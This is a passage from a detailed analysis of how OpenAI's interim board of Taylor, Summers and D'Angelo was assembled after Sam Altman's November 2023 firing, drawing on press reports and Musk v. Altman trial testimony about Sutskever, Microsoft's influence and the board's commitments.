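Altman and Taylor announced in messages to staff on 29 November that Sutskever would no longer serve on the board, but did not say why. One obvious reason is that he had signed the staff letter calling for the board to resign. Somebody would have had to argue for an exception, and by then he had let down both sides by helping to fire Altman and then abandoning the other three directors three days later.

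Sutskever's position at OpenAI made an exception harder to justify. With Altman and Brockman off the board, he would have been the only OpenAI employee on it. He would also have been supervising a chief executive he had accused in writing of lying, while investigators interviewed Sutskever for their review of the firing.

Sutskever also had a vested stake in OpenAI worth about $4 billion, judging by a text exchange among Altman, Nadella and Lightcap that Heath describes. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire most of the staff, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's holding, or $29 billion with it. The stake alone did not disqualify him, because he had served on the board for years while working for OpenAI, but he did not look independent, as members of the new board were supposed to.

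These reasons are inferences from the circumstances. The evidence about Sutskever's job is better, because Altman addressed it in writing. He told staff that he loved and respected Sutskever, harboured "zero ill will" towards him and hoped they would keep working together. He said they were "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI".

Eight days after the deal, Altman wrote warmly about Sutskever but described his position as still under discussion. Sutskever was the only senior figure at the company he described this way. In the same message, Altman said that Murati would be chief technology officer again and called Brockman his partner in running the company.

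Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. When asked why in his October 2025 deposition, he said that he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company, and he did not mention Altman's firing or the loss of his own board seat. He thought he had last spoken to Altman ten months to a year before the deposition.

Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, defended his concerns at the trial but criticised the other three. He said they had rushed the process, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

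### D'Angelo

D'Angelo, who had taken an active part in the firing, kept his seat. During the deposition, one of Musk's lawyers asked Sutskever which of the independent directors had requested the 52-page memo. "It was most likely Adam D'Angelo," Sutskever said. He did not remember the exact words, but recalled D'Angelo asking something like whether he had screenshots. Moments later he was less certain, saying the request for screenshots had come from either D'Angelo or the three independent directors together.

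On either version D'Angelo helped to assemble the case against Altman. He also shared responsibility for any failure to test it. In the memo Sutskever had suggested several colleagues whom the directors might want to talk to, but he testified that he never discussed following up those suggestions with the rest of the board. The interim board thus included a man whose own conduct was part of what the coming review had to examine. (He did not sit on the committee that oversaw it.)

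Altman and Taylor gave no reason for keeping D'Angelo. Altman thanked D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley for working towards the solution, and added that he was "excited to continue to work with Adam". Others have suggested several explanations, some with much better evidence than others.

D'Angelo's part in the talks is the best supported because Altman's messages to Murati record some of it. They show that Altman and Nadella were dealing with D'Angelo directly on Sunday, although they rejected the compromise D'Angelo was working on. *A profile of Adam D'Angelo*, Ben's Bites' summary of a Bloomberg article, calls him a key figure in the negotiations to bring Altman back.

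The voting rules also made D'Angelo's vote hard to replace, because without it Altman's side needed both Toner and McCauley, who were the least likely to agree. He could therefore expect Altman's side to take his wishes seriously, though none of this shows that he traded his vote for his seat.

Toner and McCauley wanted D'Angelo there for a different reason: he had a record of standing up to Altman. Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more engaged director after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022. He later heard questions at a dinner about OpenAI's startup fund and emailed the board to ask how it worked. The directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund.

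In April 2023 Altman emailed the board suggesting that D'Angelo step down because Quora's chatbot product gave him a conflict of interest. Brockman supported the idea for other reasons. Toner objected that the board had already agreed on a test for conflicts, which D'Angelo passed, and the proposal went no further. She came to believe that the two men were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who was supervising them more actively. This is one side's testimony, and Toner later voted to fire Altman. Still, it would explain why the departing directors trusted D'Angelo to stay, and it makes Altman unlikely to have picked him.

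D'Angelo had limited power to check Altman, though. Taylor and Summers could outvote him two to one and, if the 2016 bylaws still applied, remove him. He could force them to hold a meeting by withholding his signature, but he could not win the vote alone. His main advantage was that he had read Sutskever's memo and sat through the arguments that led to the firing, so he could tell the newcomers if Altman's account differed from what he remembered.

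Continuity explains why the parties might have wanted to keep somebody, but not why they chose D'Angelo. McCauley had been a director for five years and could have provided it just as well. So could Will Hurd, a former director who had played no part in the firing and had the staff's backing.

D'Angelo's standing in Silicon Valley is a plausible reason he stayed, but there is little direct evidence for it. He was a technology executive, while Toner was a policy researcher. The investor Vinod Khosla had attacked her and her colleagues for the "religion" of effective altruism. Toner also testified that Altman generally proposed board candidates with a commercial startup background. D'Angelo had that background, but he also had it in April 2023, when Altman wanted him off the board.

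D'Angelo most likely stayed because he was willing to make a deal, which mattered to Altman's side, and had questioned Altman often enough for Toner and McCauley to accept him as the one director to remain. Altman could accept him more easily on a board where the other two directors had not voted for the firing.

### Altman and Brockman

Before the firing, Altman and Brockman held two of the board's six votes, and Brockman was its chair. Under the settlement, they returned to the company without board seats. This was a concession, because the staff letter had objected to Brockman's removal from the board.

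The main disadvantage for Altman and Brockman of staying off the board was that they could not vote on new directors. Appointments had been one of the board's longest-running disputes. According to Heath, the directors had considered several AI safety researchers before the firing, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding an AI safety researcher. He could now recommend candidates but could no longer use his own vote to block them.

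Altman also lost his vote on the review of the firing. If he had kept it, few people outside the company would have taken a favourable result seriously. Staying off the board therefore had some value to him too, if he expected the review to favour him.

Altman was formally even easier to dismiss than before. The old board had needed four votes out of six, and now any two of the three directors could dismiss him at a meeting. But nobody was likely to try. The staff had just shown that they might leave with him, and two of the directors had joined the board as part of a deal to bring him back.

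Altman still expected to be involved in the board's work. In his message of 29 November, he listed its tasks, including finding new directors and overseeing the review, and wrote that he looked forward to "working closely with them on these crucial steps". His concession was also temporary. Heath's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI’s board after investigation into sudden firing* reported that he rejoined the board in March 2024.

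Brockman formally gave up more, because he had been chair and Taylor took that position. But his place in the company was secure. Altman told the staff that he and Brockman were "partners in running this company", and that they had never quite worked out how to show this on the organisation chart.

Altman regained full day-to-day control. Robertson and colleagues reported that, according to Murati's testimony, the problems continued after his return, and he put off decisions, avoided some controversial ones altogether and told people what they wanted to hear.

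## Choosing Bret Taylor and Larry Summers

The two sides could not complete a deal until they found people to take over the board. The old directors wanted outsiders who could stand up to Altman, and Altman wanted people he could trust not to fire him again. The candidates also had to accept within days, during a public crisis.

*How Altman returned to OpenAI* (2023), the Oman Observer's reprint of a New York Times report, describes the talks from Saturday to Tuesday as mainly about how to create a board that everyone could trust. The directors wanted people who would check Altman's power and push for an independent investigation of his behaviour. Altman's backers wanted people whom investors would take seriously but who would still look independent enough, according to a Financial Times article reposted by Today in the Markets.

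Many of the obvious candidates were unsuitable. Toner and McCauley might have welcomed an AI safety researcher, but the old board had been deadlocked for months over adding one. A venture capitalist with money in OpenAI would have reassured investors, but could hardly have supervised an inquiry into Altman. The remaining candidates were mostly well-known people from business and government with board experience and no large stake in the outcome.

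The parties were also in a hurry. Thanksgiving fell on Thursday 23 November, and one person involved told the New York Times that everyone wanted the chaos to end before then. Some investors were looking into legal action against the board.

On Sunday 19 November the two sides discussed candidates for the board. Altman's camp suggested Penny Pritzker, commerce secretary under Barack Obama, and Diane Greene, who founded the software company VMware and later ran Google's cloud business. These suggestions appear in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a longer New York Times investigation from December 2023. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who joined the meetings from home, said they were open to Altman's return if everyone could agree on new directors. But they and Altman could not agree on the candidates, and they also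 argued about whether he should regain his board seat and whether a law firm should review his leadership. That evening the directors appointed Shear instead of reinstating Altman.

### Bret Taylor

Taylor was the easy choice, partly because many people had already considered him. The old board had considered him for a seat before it fired Altman, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's profile of Altman in The New Yorker. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) praised the profile's sourcing. By Saturday 18 November, investors had drawn up a list of possible directors in case the old board resigned, and Taylor was reportedly on it.

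According to the New York Times investigation, the old directors also encouraged adding Taylor on Saturday, as one of the concessions they sought in return for considering Altman's reinstatement. Taylor "quickly won everyone's approval" and agreed to help the parties negotiate. On Sunday Chang and colleagues reported, citing several people, that he would be on the new board. The staff letter named him the next day. By then investors, employees and the directors they were trying to remove all supported him, and nobody seems to have challenged his place again.

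Bret Taylor's career helps explain why he was chosen. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* describes him as a co-creator of Google Maps and a former chief technology officer of Facebook. Investors knew he had run a large software company, Salesforce, and OpenAI's engineers could see him as a fellow engineer.

For the old board, his time at Twitter may have mattered more. Taylor chaired its board in 2022, when the company agreed to sell itself to Elon Musk for $44 billion. Musk tried to back out, and Twitter sued to make him go through with it. The directors had some reason to think that a man who had held Musk to a contract could hold his own against Altman. (Musk later sued OpenAI while Taylor was its chair, and Taylor testified at the trial.)

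Taylor also presented himself as a temporary chair. When he took over, Taylor (2023) wrote that he already "had a full plate of commitments" and intended to step away once the transitional work was done. He said he had told his board colleagues and OpenAI's management the same. A chair who plans to leave is easier to agree on, but Taylor was still chair in May 2026.

Taylor's neutrality is less clear. The Financial Times named him, Brian Chesky and Ron Conway among those who rallied to Altman's side during the crisis. McCauley had had doubts about him since the earlier discussion of a board seat, when she worried that he was too deferential to Altman. This fits poorly with the claim that he won everyone's approval. Perhaps McCauley approved of him with reservations, as the best candidate Altman's side was likely to accept.

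It would have been hard to find a Silicon Valley executive of Taylor's standing who had no connection with Altman, who had spent years running the startup incubator Y Combinator. Both sides trusted Taylor enough to let him help with the negotiations, which is decent evidence that he was fair. But he seems to have started out closer to Altman than to the directors who had fired Altman, so the choice of the remaining director mattered more.

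### The third seat

A person familiar with the talks told the Financial Times in November 2023 that the third board member, eventually Summers, had been particularly difficult to find. The parties had gone through a long list of candidates.

D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman, and Taylor had just helped to bring him back. On a board of three, the third director would probably have the deciding vote if they disagreed about whether Altman should stay or how to respond to the investigation. Both sides therefore needed to be right about this person, which might have mattered less on a board of nine.

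Accounts differ on who first proposed Larry Summers. The first New York Times report said that Altman's allies had offered the slate of D'Angelo, Summers and Taylor. It added that nobody involved had explained how Summers became an option, and that he had not responded to requests for comment. By December the newspaper had reported that D'Angelo suggested Summers when he and Altman talked on Tuesday 21 November to break the impasse, and that Altman liked the idea.

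These reports are compatible, since D'Angelo could have suggested Summers to Altman before Altman's side proposed the full slate. The timing is harder to explain, because Nadella was already asking Altman on Tuesday morning whether a board that included Summers was "still the plan". He must have heard the name before then, so either D'Angelo suggested Summers on Monday or very early on Tuesday, or somebody else thought of Summers first.

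D'Angelo is still the best guess for who suggested Summers, because the December account is the only one that names anybody and it draws on interviews with more than 25 people. But those people were anonymous, and some had an interest in presenting Summers as the old board's choice or as Altman's. The published messages do not show who suggested him.

Summers was a surprising candidate for an AI company's board. He had been Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton, president of Harvard, and an economic adviser to Obama. He sat on the boards of Block, a payments company, and Skillsoft, a software company, according to Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Jumps to Center of AI Stage With OpenAI Board Seat* (2023), and his few public comments on AI were mostly about jobs. In 2018 he warned of economic catastrophe if the United States lost its lead in AI and biotechnology to China. In December 2022 he said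 ChatGPT could be the most important general-purpose technology "since the wheel or fire", and in April 2023 he predicted that it would replace some of what doctors do before it changed the work of nurses.

This suggested that Summers took the technology seriously, but it did not show the directors what he thought about the danger of building AI that people could not control, the concern that had brought Toner and McCauley to OpenAI. Confino (2023) noted in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming’* that he also expected very large benefits from AI, a view he shared with Altman.

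The old directors chose Summers because they considered him an independent thinker with enough management experience to stand up to Altman, according to two people familiar with the negotiations whom the New York Times cited. Altman's backers got a well-known figure with connections in Washington and on Wall Street. Summers was more like Pritzker, whom they had suggested on Sunday, than like anyone the old board had been considering before the firing.

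Confino reported that Summers had been a special adviser since 2011 to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. This connection might have worried the directors, since his main appeal was his independence. It may not have mattered much in practice, as Bloomberg had not seen him publicly involved with the firm's recent investments.

Before accepting, Summers spoke from his home near Boston with D'Angelo, Altman, Nadella and others, who questioned him about his views on AI and management. He asked them about the turmoil at OpenAI and said he wanted to be sure he could act as a broker between the sides.

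The New York Times credits his arrival with pushing Altman to give up his demand for a board seat and accept an independent investigation. This is plausible, because being off the board during the investigation was less dangerous for Altman if the person with the deciding vote was someone he had spoken to and could accept. The Financial Times gives more of the credit to the directors, reporting that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley negotiated jointly and secured both concessions. Both explanations are probably true, because the directors needed something to offer Altman in return.

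### The messages of 21 November

Altman discussed the board with Microsoft throughout the last day of the talks, in a message thread with Nadella and Kevin Scott. Nadella later added Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. An earlier public version of the thread had the names of the unsuccessful candidates blacked out, but a version with the names became public during Nadella's testimony on 11 May 2026.

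On Tuesday morning Altman asked to talk because he had "a positive update, ish". He later called the situation "reasonably positive" for a five-member board and said Shear was talking to the remaining directors, GeekWire reported. Nadella asked whether the plan was still Summers, one other person and "you three". Altman said that Summers was confirmed but that the other places were "still up in air".

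"You three" most likely meant Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo. The Financial Times reported the same day that the directors were discussing a compromise in which Altman would rejoin the board. If this reading is right, the final board was the same group of five without Altman and the member still to be chosen.

Altman then asked whether one candidate would be acceptable. Nadella said no, and Scott wrote "Strong strong no". The unredacted version shows that Scott was rejecting Diane Greene, so Altman had almost certainly asked about her. Altman's camp had suggested her to the old board two days earlier.

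The Microsoft executives also came up with plenty of names of their own. These are the ones that GeekWire describes in most detail:

| Candidate | Background | Who raised the name | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Probably Altman | Nadella and Scott objected |
| Bing Gordon | Games executive and venture capitalist | Scott | Nadella objected |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Unclear | Scott called her "great" and Nadella liked the message |
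| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | Unclear |
| Ursula Burns | Former head of Xerox | Nadella | Unclear |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television president, on Netflix's board | Smith | Smith called her "solid, thoughtful, calm" |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith | Scott found her "very reasonable" |

Scott listed six more people: Amy Rao, co-chair of Human Rights Watch; Emilie Choi, president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase; Julia Hartz, co-founder of the ticketing company Eventbrite; Ciporra Herman, former finance executive at Facebook; Maynard Webb, who had run the call-centre company LiveOps; and Jeff Weiner, who had run LinkedIn. He also volunteered himself, offering to quit Microsoft for six months but adding that he was "not really serious", and Nadella gave this a thumbs down.

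Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because both had ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Greene had ties to Google, and Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board and kept connections to the company afterward. Scott had been suggesting Gordon until Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection.

A director with ties to Google would have been awkward for OpenAI as well, since Google competed with both companies. But nobody in the published parts of the thread seems to have minded ties to Microsoft. Weiner had run LinkedIn after Microsoft bought it, and Scott recommended Kilgore partly because she had been on LinkedIn's board. As one would expect, the executives appear to have been protecting Microsoft's position rather than applying a general rule about conflicts of interest.

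Later in the day Altman proposed the board that OpenAI ended up with. He asked Nadella "would you do this" and described "bret, larry summers, adam as the board and me as ceo". Taylor would handle the investigation. The proposed board now had three directors instead of five, and Altman no longer had a seat.

Smith called the idea too risky. He warned Altman that Summers, who was "smart but so mercurial", would decide Altman's future. Smith had evidently concluded that Summers would have the deciding vote on a three-person board.

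Altman did not argue that Smith was wrong. He wrote that he would accept it given his conversations with Summers and the state of the talks, and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". Then he asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella replied by asking whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

It is unclear what Altman thought was "bullshit". He might have meant giving Summers so much power over his future, losing his own board seat, or having to submit to an investigation at all. In any case, he sounds less keen than in the New York Times account, in which he liked the idea of Summers. He could easily have preferred Summers to the other available candidates and still resented the deal.

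The timing of the later messages is uncertain. GeekWire places Altman's proposal in the evening, but reports that he thanked the group for their "partnership and trust" at 2:38 p.m., apparently after they had discussed the proposal. Either the proposal came earlier in the day or the times are in different time zones. OpenAI announced the deal soon after 10 p.m. in San Francisco.

### How much influence Microsoft had

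Musk's lawsuit accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity's mission. His lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over the nonprofit's board, although Microsoft had no formal role in governing the nonprofit.

Altman repeatedly asked Microsoft's executives whether they could accept a candidate or a board. The reason Nadella gave for rejecting Greene and Gordon concerned Microsoft's competitors, not whether the two candidates would serve OpenAI's mission. When Altman thanked the group, he said he was excited to reach "a long-term configuration you can really depend on".

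Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also confronted Nadella with a podcast interview from the time of the crisis, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In it, Nadella had described Microsoft's position relative to OpenAI as "below them, above them and around them". He answered that he had been talking about the technology, and about reassuring people that Microsoft would still have its own position in AI if OpenAI imploded. His explanation is plausible, and the remark is weak evidence about the board either way.

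GeekWire reported that Nadella's defence was that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He had also said publicly that Microsoft did not want a board seat.

Both parts of this defence are true but incomplete. Altman did start the discussion, and only the old directors could appoint their successors, but Nadella did more than answer questions. On Monday he said in a television interview that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes" and would make sure that some of them happened (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). The directors also spoke with him several times on Tuesday, which they mostly spent on video calls about the new board.

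An objection could also affect the choice without reaching the old directors, who were not on the message thread. If Altman stopped proposing Greene because Nadella and Scott disliked her, the directors may never have known why, and they had no advice to ignore. GeekWire called this arrangement "something closer to a shadow veto".

That may be a little too strong, because a veto over Altman's proposals did not extend to the board's. The directors and Altman had already failed to agree on Sunday about candidates who included Greene, so she might not have joined even with Microsoft's approval. Summers joined despite Smith's objection, the most serious that anyone at Microsoft raised about the final three.

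None of the people Microsoft's executives proposed for the open places joined the interim board, partly because those places disappeared when the plan shrank from five directors to three. Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024, but the thread does not establish that she got her seat because of his suggestion. As a former head of the Gates Foundation, she was a natural candidate for the board of a very large charity.

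Microsoft's formal rights over some OpenAI decisions do not explain its influence on the choice of Taylor and Summers. A 2019 OpenAI memo gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as changes to the company's structure, mergers and payments to partners. GeekWire's description of these rights does not include choosing the nonprofit's directors.

Microsoft had much more informal power than formal power, because it had offered to hire OpenAI's staff and OpenAI still depended on its money and computing power. Altman would have been foolish to return under a board that Microsoft could not tolerate. OpenAI's structure was supposed to keep investors at a distance, so consulting Microsoft, its largest investor, about new directors was more unusual than it would have been at an ordinary company. Altman was also not OpenAI's chief executive on that Tuesday. He was a candidate for the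 position, and he was discussing who would supervise him with a company that had also offered him a job.

Meyer (2023) judged the result from the outside the next day in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, before anyone had published the messages. The result was certainly good for Microsoft, because Altman was back at OpenAI, the staff had stayed, and a board that had surprised its largest investor was gone. But Microsoft would have been happy with many other boards too, so the good result does not show that it chose this one.

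The old board's part in the selection is easy to overlook because its messages from that day are not in the thread. If the New York Times investigation is right, the directors had encouraged Taylor's appointment on Saturday, and D'Angelo, the third member of the interim board, had suggested Summers. On that account, the people who had fired Altman supported all three members, and Altman's message to Nadella reflected what he thought he could get more than his own choices.

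Microsoft's objections probably limited which candidates Altman was willing to propose. There is much less evidence that Microsoft chose the final three. The old board and Altman seem to have found them together, and Microsoft agreed to accept them.

The trial did not settle the argument, because on 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. OpenAI and its executives won on that basis, without a finding on whether Microsoft had helped anyone breach a charitable trust. Even a verdict on the substance might have revealed little about the choice of directors, because Musk's case covered years of dealings between OpenAI and Microsoft, and the thread was only one piece of evidence.

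### Criticism of the new board

The new board drew criticism almost immediately. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), experts on corporate boards objected that it was too small, lacked expertise in important areas and had no women. Toner and McCauley had been the only women on the old board.

The absence of women from the board was more striking than outsiders could have known, because ten of the 13 people mentioned for the open places in the text thread, leaving aside Scott's joke about himself, were women. Altman's camp had also suggested Pritzker. Plenty of candidates were acceptable to at least one side, but the two sides either could not agree on any of them in time or stopped trying once they had settled on a smaller board.

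Summers was a particularly awkward choice in this respect. As president of Harvard in 2005, he had suggested that innate differences between the sexes helped explain why fewer women succeeded in science and mathematics. He apologised after an outcry. Bloomberg brought the episode up again the day after OpenAI announced his appointment.

A board of three was also small for a company of OpenAI's importance. Patricia Lenkov, who runs an executive search firm, told MacLellan that good governance needs several directors who challenge one another and avoid groupthink. She wanted directors with legal and cybersecurity knowledge and experience outside the United States. But the parties had trouble agreeing on one name, and a larger board would have required them to agree on more before Thanksgiving.

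Lenkov also said the board had to communicate its "unequivocal support" for Altman. This might have helped calm the staff, but it was odd advice for directors about to oversee an investigation of him.

The lack of a specialist in AI safety was a more serious objection, given the nonprofit's mission, because its directors might have to decide whether a system was too dangerous to release. Toner, who studied AI policy professionally, had just left the board. Greg Lau, who advises boards at the recruitment firm RSR Partners, expected Summers and Taylor to bring "a sense of order" but said OpenAI needed people who really understood the debate about where AI was going.

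D'Angelo's presence on the board partly answers this objection. He had worked with AI for years, and the New York Times described him, Toner and McCauley as united by a concern that AI could become more intelligent than humans. But he also had a company to run and was now one of three directors. Taylor knew a great deal about software, but that did not mean he knew how to judge whether an AI system was safe.

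At the trial, Musk's attorney asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested came from a safety background. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He thought the challenge was to find directors with "the right sort of maturity" to make sure that OpenAI did not blow up. He called the old board's handling of the firing "amateur city".

This is a mostly fair diagnosis of that week. The old board's worst mistakes were in how it prepared and explained the firing, and more knowledge of AI safety would not have prevented them. But Nadella was answering a question about who should control OpenAI from then on, and the board still had a duty to consider safety even though the crisis had another cause. An experienced board with no safety specialist might handle the next dispute with its chief executive more smoothly and still miss a dangerous product decision.

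One of the harshest criticisms of the new board came from *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American. It accused OpenAI of replacing idealists with "a who's who of Rot Economy capitalists", meaning people who pursue growth at any cost, and described the nonprofit board as "entirely subordinate to Altman". This overstated Altman's control, since he had lost his seat, faced an investigation and had to accept a deciding vote that his own allies considered risky. The criticism of the change in the directors' backgrounds was better supported, since two people from AI policy and technology governance had left and a software executive and an economist had joined.

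The Information drew the opposite conclusion a few days later. A person familiar with the situation said that Microsoft and other investors were not expected to get seats on the enlarged nine-member board, and the publication took this as a sign that the directors would put safety practices ahead of investors' returns. (Microsoft did get a nonvoting observer.) That conclusion was also optimistic, because keeping investors off a board removes one source of commercial pressure but does not add anyone who knows about safety.

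The best defence of the interim board was that it was meant to be temporary. Experience of boards and institutions was arguably more useful for recruiting directors and overseeing an investigation than technical knowledge of AI. Taylor promised to build "a qualified and diverse board". But in the meantime, the three men had the nonprofit board's full authority over OpenAI, including deciding whether a new system was safe to release, and they would choose the next directors.

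## From agreement in principle to a sitting board

OpenAI announced the deal late on 21 November in a post on X. The company said that the two sides had agreed in principle on Altman's return as chief executive, and that Taylor would chair an "initial board" whose other members were Summers and D'Angelo. "We are collaborating to figure out the details," it added. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* printed the post in full.

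On Saturday, The Verge had reported an earlier agreement in principle, but it fell through within a day. This time OpenAI announced the deal itself and named the new directors, so backing out would have been embarrassing for anyone.

### What the announcement left open

OpenAI did not mention Microsoft, the three departing directors, a review of the firing, or how long the "initial" board would last. Reporters got most of this information from unnamed sources.

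One of those sources told Axios that the agreement included a plan for an independent investigation into the events behind the firing. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* described a slightly broader inquiry, into Altman himself as well as the events, and reported that it had been announced earlier in the week and would "continue". This was probably the inquiry Shear had promised when he took the job. If so, the old directors only had to make sure that Altman's return did not cancel it.

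Readers had to compare the new board with the old to work out who was leaving. On 22 November, Meyer described Toner and McCauley as already out. Several days later, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* still called the departing directors "soon-to-be-former", which proved more accurate.

SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023) reported that, according to a source who spoke to The Verge, the initial board's only purpose was to vet and appoint a board of up to nine people, who would "reset the governance of OpenAI". Meyer, also relying on The Verge, wrote that both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on the larger board. Nadella publicly called the changes "a first essential step".

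### The formal handover

In practice, the old management was back almost immediately. Brockman posted on the night of the deal that he was returning and "getting back to coding tonight". Platformer observed that by the following Monday, the team at work looked almost identical to the one there on the morning of the firing.

The legal handover took eight days. On 29 November Toner (2023) wrote that she had "officially resigned" that day. She posted this at 5:20 p.m. in California, 13 minutes after Taylor announced that he had written to the staff as chair. If she meant this literally, she had remained a director for the week after the deal. If McCauley had too, the two could still have stopped the handover, though doing so would have meant removing a chief executive who was already back at work.

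To complete the deal, the directors had to elect Taylor and Summers, reappoint Altman, accept or record three departures, and end Shear's appointment. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 lists Shear among the people it paid, so his appointment was a real one. Altman acknowledged at the trial that the outgoing board had rehired him and appointed its successors, so those votes presumably came before the resignations or took effect at the same time. The exact order is not public.

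D'Angelo stayed on the board. His entry in the tax data that the news organisation ProPublica publishes does not refer to an explanatory schedule, presumably because he served all year. The entries for Taylor, Summers, Toner and McCauley do, as do those for Altman, Brockman and the three directors who left earlier in the year. The filing shows no pay in 2023 for any member of the interim board.

Murati went back to her old job as chief technology officer. Altman thanked three researchers who had rejoined the company and told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

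No written settlement between the two sides has become public. None appears in the press coverage of *Musk v. Altman*, although the jury saw private messages from the negotiation and, as Courthouse News reported, watched recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley. Some paperwork must exist, because directors who act without a meeting have to sign something. But resignation letters and a resolution electing two people would have been enough to change the board, and neither would need to promise a review.

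The best record of what the new board undertook to do is therefore what its chair and chief executive told the staff.

### The commitments of 29 November

Altman and Taylor each wrote a message to the company that afternoon, and OpenAI published both. Taylor also posted a separate statement about his own plans. Between them they made five commitments:

| Subject | What they promised | What they did not specify |
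|---|---|---|
| New directors | A "qualified, diverse Board" with experience "from technology to safety to policy" | How many directors, by when, and who could propose them |
| The firing | A committee of the board to oversee a review of "the recent events" | The questions, the deadline, and whether anyone outside would see the findings |
| Governance | Changes that would let "all stakeholders" trust OpenAI | Any particular change |
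| Microsoft | A non-voting observer | What the observer could see and attend |
| Taylor | To step away after the "transitional tasks" | When the tasks would count as finished |

The commitment on new directors was the most concrete in substance, because Taylor named safety as one of the fields the board should cover. He thereby at least acknowledged the expertise the board had lost with Toner. But the commitment no longer included the figure of nine directors. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, noted that Taylor did not specify how many directors he would add.

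The interim board's job had also grown. The Verge's source had described a board that would only choose its successors, but by 29 November the three directors were also going to stabilise the company, change its governance and oversee the review.

The participants described the review differently. Altman called it "an independent review of recent events". Taylor called the committee "independent" and promised that it would oversee "a review". Minutes later, Toner wrote that the incoming board had announced "a full independent review to determine the best next steps". Taylor had not called the review full or said that it would determine anything.

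Toner was publicly relying on a stronger promise than the one Taylor had published. She may have been repeating what the others had told her in private, and may also have been trying to hold them to it. The exact wording may not be significant, because people writing to reassure hundreds of employees do not weigh every adjective.

A more serious problem was that Taylor's message told the staff the board was "thrilled that Sam, Mira and Greg are back together leading the company". This was natural to say to people who had nearly all threatened to leave, but awkward from a man about to oversee an inquiry into whether the previous board had been right to remove two of the three. Altman thanked Taylor and Summers, along with Hurd and Chesky, for having "put their lives on hold" to support the mission. Taylor confirmed on 8 December that he and Summers were the members of the independent committee.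 They were the only directors available for it, because the third, D'Angelo, had voted for the firing.

The promise about governance was the vaguest. Taylor wanted users, customers, employees, partners and community members to be able to trust that OpenAI would "continue to thrive". A governance reform could easily satisfy all these groups without making the chief executive easier to supervise, and Toner said the difficulty of supervising him had led to the firing.

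In a personal post, Taylor listed the board's priorities as stabilising the company, expanding the board and improving governance procedures, and wrote that he would then leave the oversight of OpenAI "in the good hands of board colleagues". He did not repeat this plan in his letter to the staff. He probably did intend to leave, but improving governance has no natural end, so he could stay for years without clearly going back on his word.

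### Microsoft's observer

Microsoft, which previously had no role on the board, gained a non-voting observer. An observer can hear the directors' discussions and speak to them, but has no vote to bargain with and cannot block a decision. Hearing things earlier still mattered a good deal to Microsoft, because it had learned of Altman's dismissal only moments before it happened.

Altman told staff he was "excited" about the arrangement and praised four Microsoft executives, including Nadella and Scott, because they "had our backs". The old directors, or someone else in the negotiations, had still kept Microsoft from getting a board vote.

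Microsoft's observer seat would not necessarily have prevented another surprise, though. If the four directors dismissed Altman by signing documents without a meeting, as the bylaws suggest, an observer would have had no meeting to attend. Microsoft's main safeguard was that it could tolerate the new directors, and that they knew what had happened to the last directors who had not kept Microsoft informed.

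Meyer thought on 22 November that the deal had given Microsoft one less reason to worry about regulators, since hiring OpenAI's staff would have looked like a merger. But on 8 December the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on whether the partnership itself amounted to a merger (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023).

The CMA published its decision in March 2025 as *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA found that Microsoft acquired the right to appoint an observer in December 2023, shortly after Altman and Taylor announced the observer seat, and gave it up in July 2024. It also concluded that Microsoft had been an "influential actor, rather than driver" of Altman's return. Because the CMA had seen internal documents from both companies, its conclusion is useful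 support for the view that Microsoft limited the choice of directors but did not choose them.

### Promises that fell due later

According to Platformer, the old board had won D'Angelo's seat, a say in choosing the new directors, and the investigation by holding out. A source familiar with the outgoing directors' thinking also described D'Angelo's place to Axios as a seat they had kept.

Toner and McCauley received the first two terms before they resigned. D'Angelo was still on the board, and they had already helped choose Taylor and Summers. But the investigation had not yet happened, and neither had the appointment of the larger board that would decide what OpenAI became. They gave up their votes on 29 November in exchange for both, and then had to trust other people to deliver them.

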